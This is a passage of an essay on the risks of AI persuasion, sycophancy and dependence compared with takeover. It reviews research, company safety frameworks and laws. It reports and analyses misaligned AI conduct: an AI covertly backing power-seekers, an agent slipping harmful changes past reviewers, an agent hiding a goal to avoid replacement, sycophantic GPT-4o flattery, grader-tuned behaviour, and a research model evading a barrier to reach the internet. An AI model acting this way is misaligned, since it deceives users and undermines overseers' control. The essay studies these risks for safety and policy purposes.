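He suggested that even a 10% increase in how well an idea spreads would be "a big deal". The effect depends on how well the idea already spreads. If each believer persuades an average of 0.5 other people, 100 initial believers eventually become 200, and raising the average to 0.55 increases that total only to 222. If each persuades 0.95, the same 10% increase raises the average to 1.045, and the number of believers keeps growing when the idea would otherwise have died out.

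Kokotajlo predicted that AI would cause a gradual and fairly modest decline in people's collective ability to work out what is true, rather than drive the world insane. He worried about even a modest decline because, if people have only a few years in which they can still prevent a takeover, confusion during those years could keep them from doing so, even if they would have recovered later. He also thought that such a decline could make war, revolution and terrorism more likely.

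He gave a 5% chance that this problem was more important than alignment. He doubted that truth would win if every side had equally good tools, because the internet had not had that effect. The later experiments on conspiracy theories offer a little more hope, since limiting a chatbot to accurate arguments weakened its case for the theories but not its case against them. But a propagandist would have no reason to limit a chatbot this way.

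The subtitle of Kokotajlo's essay called this "AI takeover without takeoff or agency". Readers objected that systems without goals would have no reason to take over. They said he had instead described a factor that makes other catastrophes more likely, or a way for some people to gain power over others. He conceded that the subtitle was a mistake, but still thought a world ruled by an ideology and its persuasion tools could be called an unusual kind of AI takeover.

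Another reader argued that the values that spread best under new conditions will usually resemble those already common, so persuasion tools are unlikely to fill the world with people devoted to making paperclips. Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips, but replied that technology may be changing faster than ideas can adapt to it, and that values can spread well without being good. The reply is fair, since the selection of memes favours whatever people copy, but it shows only that values could get worse and gives no reason to expect a change large enough to be catastrophic.

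### A risk perhaps ten times smaller

Beth Barnes, who later co-wrote METR's October review, examined the same danger in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She guessed that the danger was about a tenth as large as the risk from standard alignment failures, in which AI systems seek power.

Barnes was doubtful partly because she thought, like Mercier, that humans should have evolved defences against manipulation, which would leave a stranger few easy ways to change what someone does. She also noted that past attempts to develop extreme persuasion, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had achieved little.

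This reasoning applies best to short conversations with people the listener has no reason to trust. Barnes pointed out that friends and partners probably influence people much more, and that persuasion had always been limited by how much time a persuader could spend on each person. An AI companion or assistant does not have that limit. She imagined an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters, so its user comes to trust it on questions where they can't check the answer. She gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and the same chance for a companion as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner. She gave 15% for an AI that could win the trust of someone who had been warned that it might lie, and called all three estimates "very made-up numbers".

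The estimate of "ten times smaller" covers only the persuasion risk that is separate from alignment. Barnes suggested that about a quarter of the catastrophes caused by alignment failure might also involve persuasion across a whole society. If the risk of catastrophe from alignment failure is 10%, the separate persuasion risk would be 1%, and misaligned systems that also persuade people on a large scale would add another 2.5 percentage points. On her numbers, most of the danger from AI persuasion comes from systems with goals.

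She also sketched pessimistic, central and optimistic scenarios for five and ten years ahead, though not as firm predictions. The first five years have now passed.

| Scenario | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Central, 2026: assistants learn from feedback to argue for what their users already think | Leading chatbots often side with users whom other people judge to be in the wrong |
| Pessimistic, 2026: 30% of young single people regularly talk to an AI companion | OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened attachment to it, but this is a different measure and does not cover companion apps |
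| Central, 2031: 1% of people give money to AI-assisted cults or regularly chat with an AI that promotes one | Some users spread AI personas in 2025, though Lopez guessed there were at most a few tens of thousands |

Barnes correctly warned that training on simple customer feedback would produce sycophantic systems, which tell people what they want to hear. Kokotajlo was less accurate about the technology. About a year after his essay, he was unsure whether chatbots would ever matter much as persuasion tools, but they have since beaten elite debaters in typed conversations. Still, most of the effect of a single conversation fades, and eight weeks of covert arguments hardly changed voters' opinions. No experiment has yet tested Barnes's most worrying case, in which someone relies for years on an assistant they have good reason to trust.

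Both writers thought that persuasion would matter most as a separate danger if it became powerful well before AI could make long-term plans. That interval now looks short or nonexistent, because METR thinks agents could already start small rogue deployments, and there is not yet good evidence that AI persuasion has changed a whole society. Barnes added a note saying that her essay had concentrated too much on which capability would come first. She thought the larger danger might arise if developers solved alignment in a narrow sense, so that AI did what people asked, but people were not wise enough to stop persuasion from distorting how they decide what to ask for.

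### Losing influence little by little

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile system.

Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that mistreats its citizens risks losing taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Suppose that AI does most of the work in a country and the government raises most of its money by taxing AI companies. Citizens can still vote and protest, but strikes no longer hurt the government much, which can also police protests with machines. Each company replaced its staff only to keep up with competitors, and no one decided that citizens should lose their influence.

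This argument hardly depends on AI goals. It does not depend much on cognitive hazard either, because people could understand exactly what was happening and still lack the power to stop it. Worse reasoning would make gradual loss of control more likely, because people would be slower to notice it or less able to act together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. In its pathway, AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford basic needs.

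The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe comes from an overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative one comes from many smaller harms that weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. For example, a pandemic could do much more damage if years of AI-generated falsehoods had destroyed citizens' trust in health advice and years of reliance on AI had left doctors less able to work when computers fail.

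Her distinction is about how a catastrophe unfolds, so it does not exactly match the one between takeover and cognitive hazard. An AI system with a goal could cause accumulative harm by weakening institutions over decades. Cognitive hazard fits the accumulative pattern best, because its effects on individuals are usually small and become a catastrophe only in combination with something else, such as a war or an epidemic.

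*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and his co-authors, points out that both accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is questionable because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and the people who run them. A society in serious decline might be unable to keep improving its AI, which would slow the process that was harming it. The assumption becomes more plausible once machines can run the factories and power stations too. Gradual disempowerment also doesn't require society as a whole to decline, because the economy could prosper while most people lost their share in it.

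### When the two risks combine

An AI system seeking power might gain it by persuading people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that such a system would not need to be extraordinarily persuasive. Lenin and Hitler took over countries with ordinary human abilities, so a more capable AI could choose an ambitious person and help them do the same. Since most people who seek that much power fail, it could back many of them at once and give more help to those who made progress. It might also start with the head of an AI company, whose products already reach a huge number of people.

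The essay's opponent replies that power is hard to win because everyone else is competing for it and adapts to new tricks. A computer stays vulnerable until someone fixes the fault, but people who see a strange new movement growing will resist it. How much this resistance matters depends on how often an attempt exposes the AI. If the AI tries one person after another, with a 1% chance of success each time, and failed attempts have no consequences, it will almost certainly succeed eventually. But if each attempt also has a 5% chance of exposing it, and exposure ends the effort, its overall chance of success is one in six, however long it continues.

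Commenters on the essay raise two further difficulties. The first is that AI might take longer to surpass humans at persuasion than at advanced mathematics, because evolution shaped us to persuade one another but not to do advanced mathematics. The second is that an AI that had won power through persuasion might still need people to run factories and repair power lines, which would leave them some control over it. One commenter replies that the AI could convince everyone that alignment was solved, wait until people had built enough robots to replace them, and only then take over.

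This combination is takeover in the full sense, with cognitive harm as a means. The essay cites people with "AI psychosis" as evidence that AI can already get people to act on its behalf. This evidence is weak because those people mostly acted on beliefs that a chatbot had affirmed, and no one has shown that a chatbot chose them to carry out a plan.

The two risks can also combine without any persuasion, if people have become too dependent on AI to resist it. Suppose a misaligned agent needs to get three harmful changes past the engineers who review its work. If they catch 90% of such changes, and their mistakes are independent, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all three through. If years of relying on AI have reduced the share they catch to 80%, its chance is 8 in 1,000, so a modest loss of skill has made success eight times as likely. If all three changes exploit the same blind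 spot, the engineers will either catch them all or miss them all. The agent's chance then only doubles, from 10% to 20%, but it is much higher to begin with.

In this example, the agent did not cause the loss of skill or get its goal from it. Dependence could also make a takeover harder to reverse. People might discover what the agent had done but be unable to shut it down because hospitals, banks and the power grid no longer worked without it.

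A system with goals might also change people's values without seizing control of anything. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* describes an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could hide this preference and hope to take over the world later. Or it could design an attractive flag with stripes and an X, invent some slang, and gradually get people to make more of what it likes. If taking over 1% of the world gives the AI about 1% of the future, doing so reliably is worth ten times as much to it, on average, as a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting everything.

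That comparison assumes that a small influence would last, but fashions pass, and rival systems might push people in other directions. It also assumes that twice as much influence is worth twice as much to the AI, which would not be true of an AI that could achieve its goal only with complete control. The essay suggests that systems trying to change values would be easier to spot than ones lying in wait. But it also suggests that a system talking to billions of people could subtly take its values for granted in conversation, which would be hard to spot.

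Stripes on flags would harm no one, and the essay accepts that people might benefit from such an exchange. A commenter adds that the danger depends on how demanding the AI's values are, since an AI that wanted people to spend all their time making stripes would be a serious problem. Whether this would count as takeover depends on whether people could still stop the AI. If they could but no longer wanted to, because it had changed what they cared about, the result may be as bad as a takeover. It would also be much harder to recognise, because people's values change for good reasons too.

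### Whether the distinction will last

These combinations suggest an objection to separating the two risks. Chatbots are turning into agents that plan. Training made OpenAI's o3 more responsive to its estimate of its grader's preferences. If training also makes chatbots more responsive to users' approval, a chatbot that now flatters from habit might start to flatter as a strategy. Cognitive hazard would then be another effect of misaligned goals, and alignment research would be the way to deal with it. Barnes made a similar point when she described the difficulty of training a system to explain correctly, instead of merely to persuade, as a special case of the alignment problem.

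Kokotajlo's discussion with his readers suggests that the distinction between an AI agent and a tool without goals may also matter less than it seems. He compared two cases: in one, an AI agent persuades people to fill the world with paperclips; in the other, people foolishly use a persuasion tool on themselves until they too are devoted to paperclips, then keep using it to stay that way. The world ends up the same in both cases.

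The objection is right that AI systems will become harder to sort into those with goals and those without. But the two risks are different ways that harm can happen, and one system can pose both. In Kokotajlo's example, shutting down the agent may not be enough because it can resist or plan around the attempt, whereas the tool will not resist, although its users might. The adaptation test still distinguishes the two cases when their results look alike.

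Not every goal leads to takeover. An agent that flattered people only to win their approval could mislead them, but it would have no reason to escape their control, unlike an agent that flattered them to avoid being switched off.

The objection fails most clearly for dependence, which can develop even when an AI is aligned. A doctor who works with an accurate and obedient AI gets less practice at finding tumours alone, and has less reason to keep practising as the AI becomes more reliable. Better alignment could therefore reduce the risk of takeover while increasing the loss of skill.

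## Which safeguards and rules address which risk

Many safeguards address only one of the two risks. Better alignment, for example, would not stop people from losing skills. Companies designed most of their defences against takeover to prevent a system from doing something they did not allow. A chatbot that misleads people by agreeing with them is doing what its training rewarded, in the chat window where it is supposed to work, so those defences don't address it.

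### Containing a system that plans

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, employee use and public release. The document followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded from the incident that isolating a very capable model from other computers is not enough to contain it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

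OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out. If a research model reaches the internet, monitors alert security staff and pause its work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself fails. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

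In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get past a barrier and gain limited internet access, but monitors caught it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

None of this would have protected the man who thought his neighbours were spying on him. His chatbot crossed no network barrier, and a test for hidden goals would have found nothing if it had none. A halt system could have stopped the chatbot, but only after someone had noticed the harm. Monitoring could help with both risks, because software that scans conversations for signs of an escape could also scan them for signs of a delusional spiral.

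Removing flattery also does little to protect against a system that plans toward its own goals. Suppose a developer trains all the sycophancy out of an agent that has a hidden goal of avoiding replacement. The agent will contradict its users when they are wrong, and they may trust it more as a result. It could then mislead them about matters that affect whether it is replaced.

### The withdrawal of an over-agreeable GPT-4o

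OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had enough evidence of the problem to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

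The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but measuring users' approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

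OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings were good. This correction is sensible because the testers' vague unease had been a better guide than the ratings.

OpenAI could withdraw the bad update quickly because the model did not resist. A model with the goal of avoiding replacement might have behaved better as soon as complaints began. But the withdrawal was an incomplete repair because it left the ordinary level of flattery in place. Most of the dated reports in Morrin and colleagues' study put the start of the harm between April and September 2025, and five of those six months came after the withdrawal.

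### Changing what training rewards

Training pushes models to flatter users, so the most direct remedy is to change what training rewards. Differences between companies' models suggest that this can work. In the same test conversations, GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, while Grok 4.20 usually did. The comparison does not show which differences in training were responsible.

Partial fixes have often left other ways for harm to occur. After Williams and colleagues filtered a simulated chatbot's training data, it learned subtler tricks. Context swapping failed in a simulated news feed, and chatbots limited to accurate arguments could still promote conspiracy theories a little.

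Companies could also ask for ratings after people have seen how the advice turned out. The ratings in the Claude records suggest this would catch more of the advice people come to regret, though it would still miss errors they never discover.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their chatbots flattering, since flattery makes people more willing to return. A company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is an argument for rules that apply to every company.

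### Limits on long or emotional conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation, after it behaved erratically in long ones. OpenAI later had ChatGPT suggest breaks during long sessions, and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

The evidence for such limits is indirect. Spirals usually develop in long conversations, and GPT-5.4 handled self-harm worse when given a longer history. Neither finding shows that ending conversations sooner would help people.

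Judging by the formal models, how much a limit on conversation length helps depends on whether beliefs fade between conversations. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, an undecided user can't become 99% sure of a falsehood in fewer than twelve rounds. A limit of eleven rounds would therefore prevent a catastrophic spiral within one conversation, but she would start the next one with the belief she had already reached. If beliefs fade when nothing reinforces them, as Ghosh and colleagues assume, a break gives them time to fade. Otherwise a limit only slows the spiral. People can also get around limits, as did the user who pasted the same ritual message into one conversation after another.

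Limits on emotional behaviour could stop a chatbot from declaring love or claiming to be conscious, without restricting how long conversations last. In the chat logs of people who came to harm, conversations with romantic messages tended to be longer, though the messages may not have been the cause. Users would lose less from such limits than from a sudden cut-off. For example, Angela, who called her chatbot her "big sister", could still have asked it how to deal with an abusive manager.

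### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

General warnings have had mixed results. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken the effect of flattery, and warning writers about biased suggestions did not protect them. But simulated users who knew how a chatbot chose its messages did much better.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an October 2026 experiment with more specific warnings. In it, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money.

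About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

| Measure | Ordinary window | With disclosures |
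|---|---|---|
| Average shift in belief towards the chatbot's aim, out of 100 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Average rise in confidence, out of 100 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Agreement that the chatbot had good intentions, out of 7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The disclosures reduced the shift in belief by 78%, and the true difference between the groups is probably 8 to 16 points. They affected people's views of the chatbot's ethics more than their plans to follow the advice. Even with the disclosures, participants offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

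No group saw the opening notice alone, so the experiment can't show whether the tags and explanations added anything to it. People who had just read that a chatbot was manipulative may also have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds. Each person took part in only one session, and the tags may lose their effect once people get used to them.

The bigger obstacle is finding the manipulation. In this experiment, the chatbot identified it for the researchers by writing a plan before each reply that named its tactic and aim, and the interface displayed both. The researchers had also tried using a language model to find the tactics from the conversation alone, but its labels matched theirs only slightly more often than chance. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other on the labels.

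An interface that relies on such a plan suits a chatbot that someone has given a hidden objective, but only if the chatbot's operator is willing to expose that objective, which a propagandist would not be. It doesn't suit a chatbot that flatters from habit, because there is no plan to display, or one that is plotting against its users, because it would have no reason to write an honest plan.

### What the companies' own rules cover

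In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning an ability that could lead to severe harm without extra safeguards. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

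*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains that Google tested for this ability by telling its model to manipulate people and measuring how well it succeeded. The framework treats manipulation as a misuse risk, and this is a reasonable test for misuse. Misalignment has a separate threshold, which a model reaches when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

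Sycophancy falls between the two categories, since nobody is misusing the chatbot and it may not be undermining anyone's control. A threshold for persuasive ability could also miss a weak influence on a huge number of people.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. A revision in April 2025 removed persuasion, less than two weeks before the GPT-4o update, and left it to the company's usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, includes harmful manipulation again. It sets three levels of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation.

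OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing beforehand. This makes sense for propaganda campaigns, which may show up only as a pattern across many accounts, but less so for flattery, which OpenAI could have measured before it released the GPT-4o update. Unplanned flattery also falls outside the framework's definition of harmful manipulation, "strategic distortion of human behavior".

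The framework's definition of severe harm supports the same conclusion. Its examples are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If 60 people died over a year after separate conversations with the same chatbot, it would be hard to call that one incident. These rules may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rulebook.

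### European law

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A system breaks the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
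- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act can therefore apply to a technique that distorts behaviour even if nobody aimed to distort it. Its preamble adds that a company need not have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" seems to require some intention behind the technique.

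*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which discusses a draft with very similar wording, suggests judging purpose from a system's behaviour, using the same functional idea of intent as Carroll and colleagues. This test would exclude accidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines come closer to covering cognitive hazard, because they say a system might learn manipulative techniques from training on feedback without any human intending it.

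The frightened man would still have a difficult case. He would have to show that the system's agreement with him was a manipulative technique, and that it led him to a harmful decision, such as attacking a neighbour. A false belief alone would not be enough. Franklin and colleagues saw this as a loophole, because a system could change what someone wants now and affect their behaviour only much later. They proposed that the ban also cover distorting people's preferences.

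The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats harmful manipulation as one of four major risks. This category is about models that enable "strategic" distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so it fits an influence campaign better than a chatbot that tends to agree with its users.

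### American states

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires suicide procedures, as well as regular reminders to take a break for users the company knows are minors. Neither law requires proof that the company meant to influence anyone. Reminders that the chatbot is not a person may do little about delusions, since many people in delusional spirals know they are talking to an AI and have come to believe that it is sentient.

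California's legislature also passed a bill that would have addressed sycophancy directly by keeping children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors.

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for tests before release, independent audits and direct notice to users who had seen harmful outputs. Their letter is not a law, but they warned that such outputs might break existing laws. The letter describes the hazard more accurately than most of the formal rules, because it focuses on what the chatbot produces, whether or not anyone planned it.

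States have also begun to act on loss of control. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged incidents in which AI agents escaped from testing environments, EconoTimes reports.

| Rule | Would it cover a chatbot that feeds a delusion by agreeing? | Would it cover an agent that escapes to avoid shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | No, unless someone is misusing the chatbot | Yes, under misalignment |
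| OpenAI's 2026 framework | Probably not | Yes, under loss of control |
| EU ban on manipulation | Perhaps, if the user makes a harmful decision | Only if it also manipulates people |
| EU code of practice | Probably not | Yes, under loss of control |
| New York and California companion laws | Only in part, mainly if the user mentions suicide | No |

### Objections to regulating influence on thought

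Rules against distorting people's beliefs might restrict speech, unlike rules against escaping agents. A government that can punish a chatbot for spreading a false belief could use the same power against its critics. American law also protects people's right to receive information, so users as well as companies could object to such rules. In a May 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at that early stage that a companion chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, which left the question open.

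One reply is to regulate how companies train and test chatbots instead of what chatbots may say. For example, a requirement to test for sycophancy before release does not ban any particular statement. This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because the requirement is still meant to change what chatbots say.

Another objection is that such rules are paternalistic. Adults are free to consult astrologers and choose friends who flatter them, and many daily chatbot users say chatbots improve their lives. A ban on warm or agreeable chatbots would override their judgement. But people can't make an informed choice about an influence they don't notice, and most participants who wrote with a biased assistant did not notice the bias. A candid default would respect both points if adults could switch to a more agreeable style after learning its effects. There is a stronger case for giving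 children and people in a crisis protection they can't switch off.

The hardest objection is that someone has to decide which beliefs are distorted. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and treated their wish to reform society as a symptom. Even well-meaning people make mistakes, and some suspicions that sound paranoid turn out to be true. Extending the EU's ban to preferences would make this problem worse, because what someone ought to want can't be checked against facts.

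A regulator can avoid some of these judgements by testing for consistency. It could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side, and see whether the chatbot supports whoever is asking. It could also present the same evidence about the neighbours as a user who is convinced they are spies, then as one who doubts it. If the chatbot's conclusion changes with the user's opinion, the regulator can tell that it is sycophantic without knowing who was right.

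Such a test would not detect a chatbot that told everyone the same falsehood. To detect that, someone has to decide what is true, and the case for letting governments decide is much weaker for political and religious questions than for questions like whether a museum exists.
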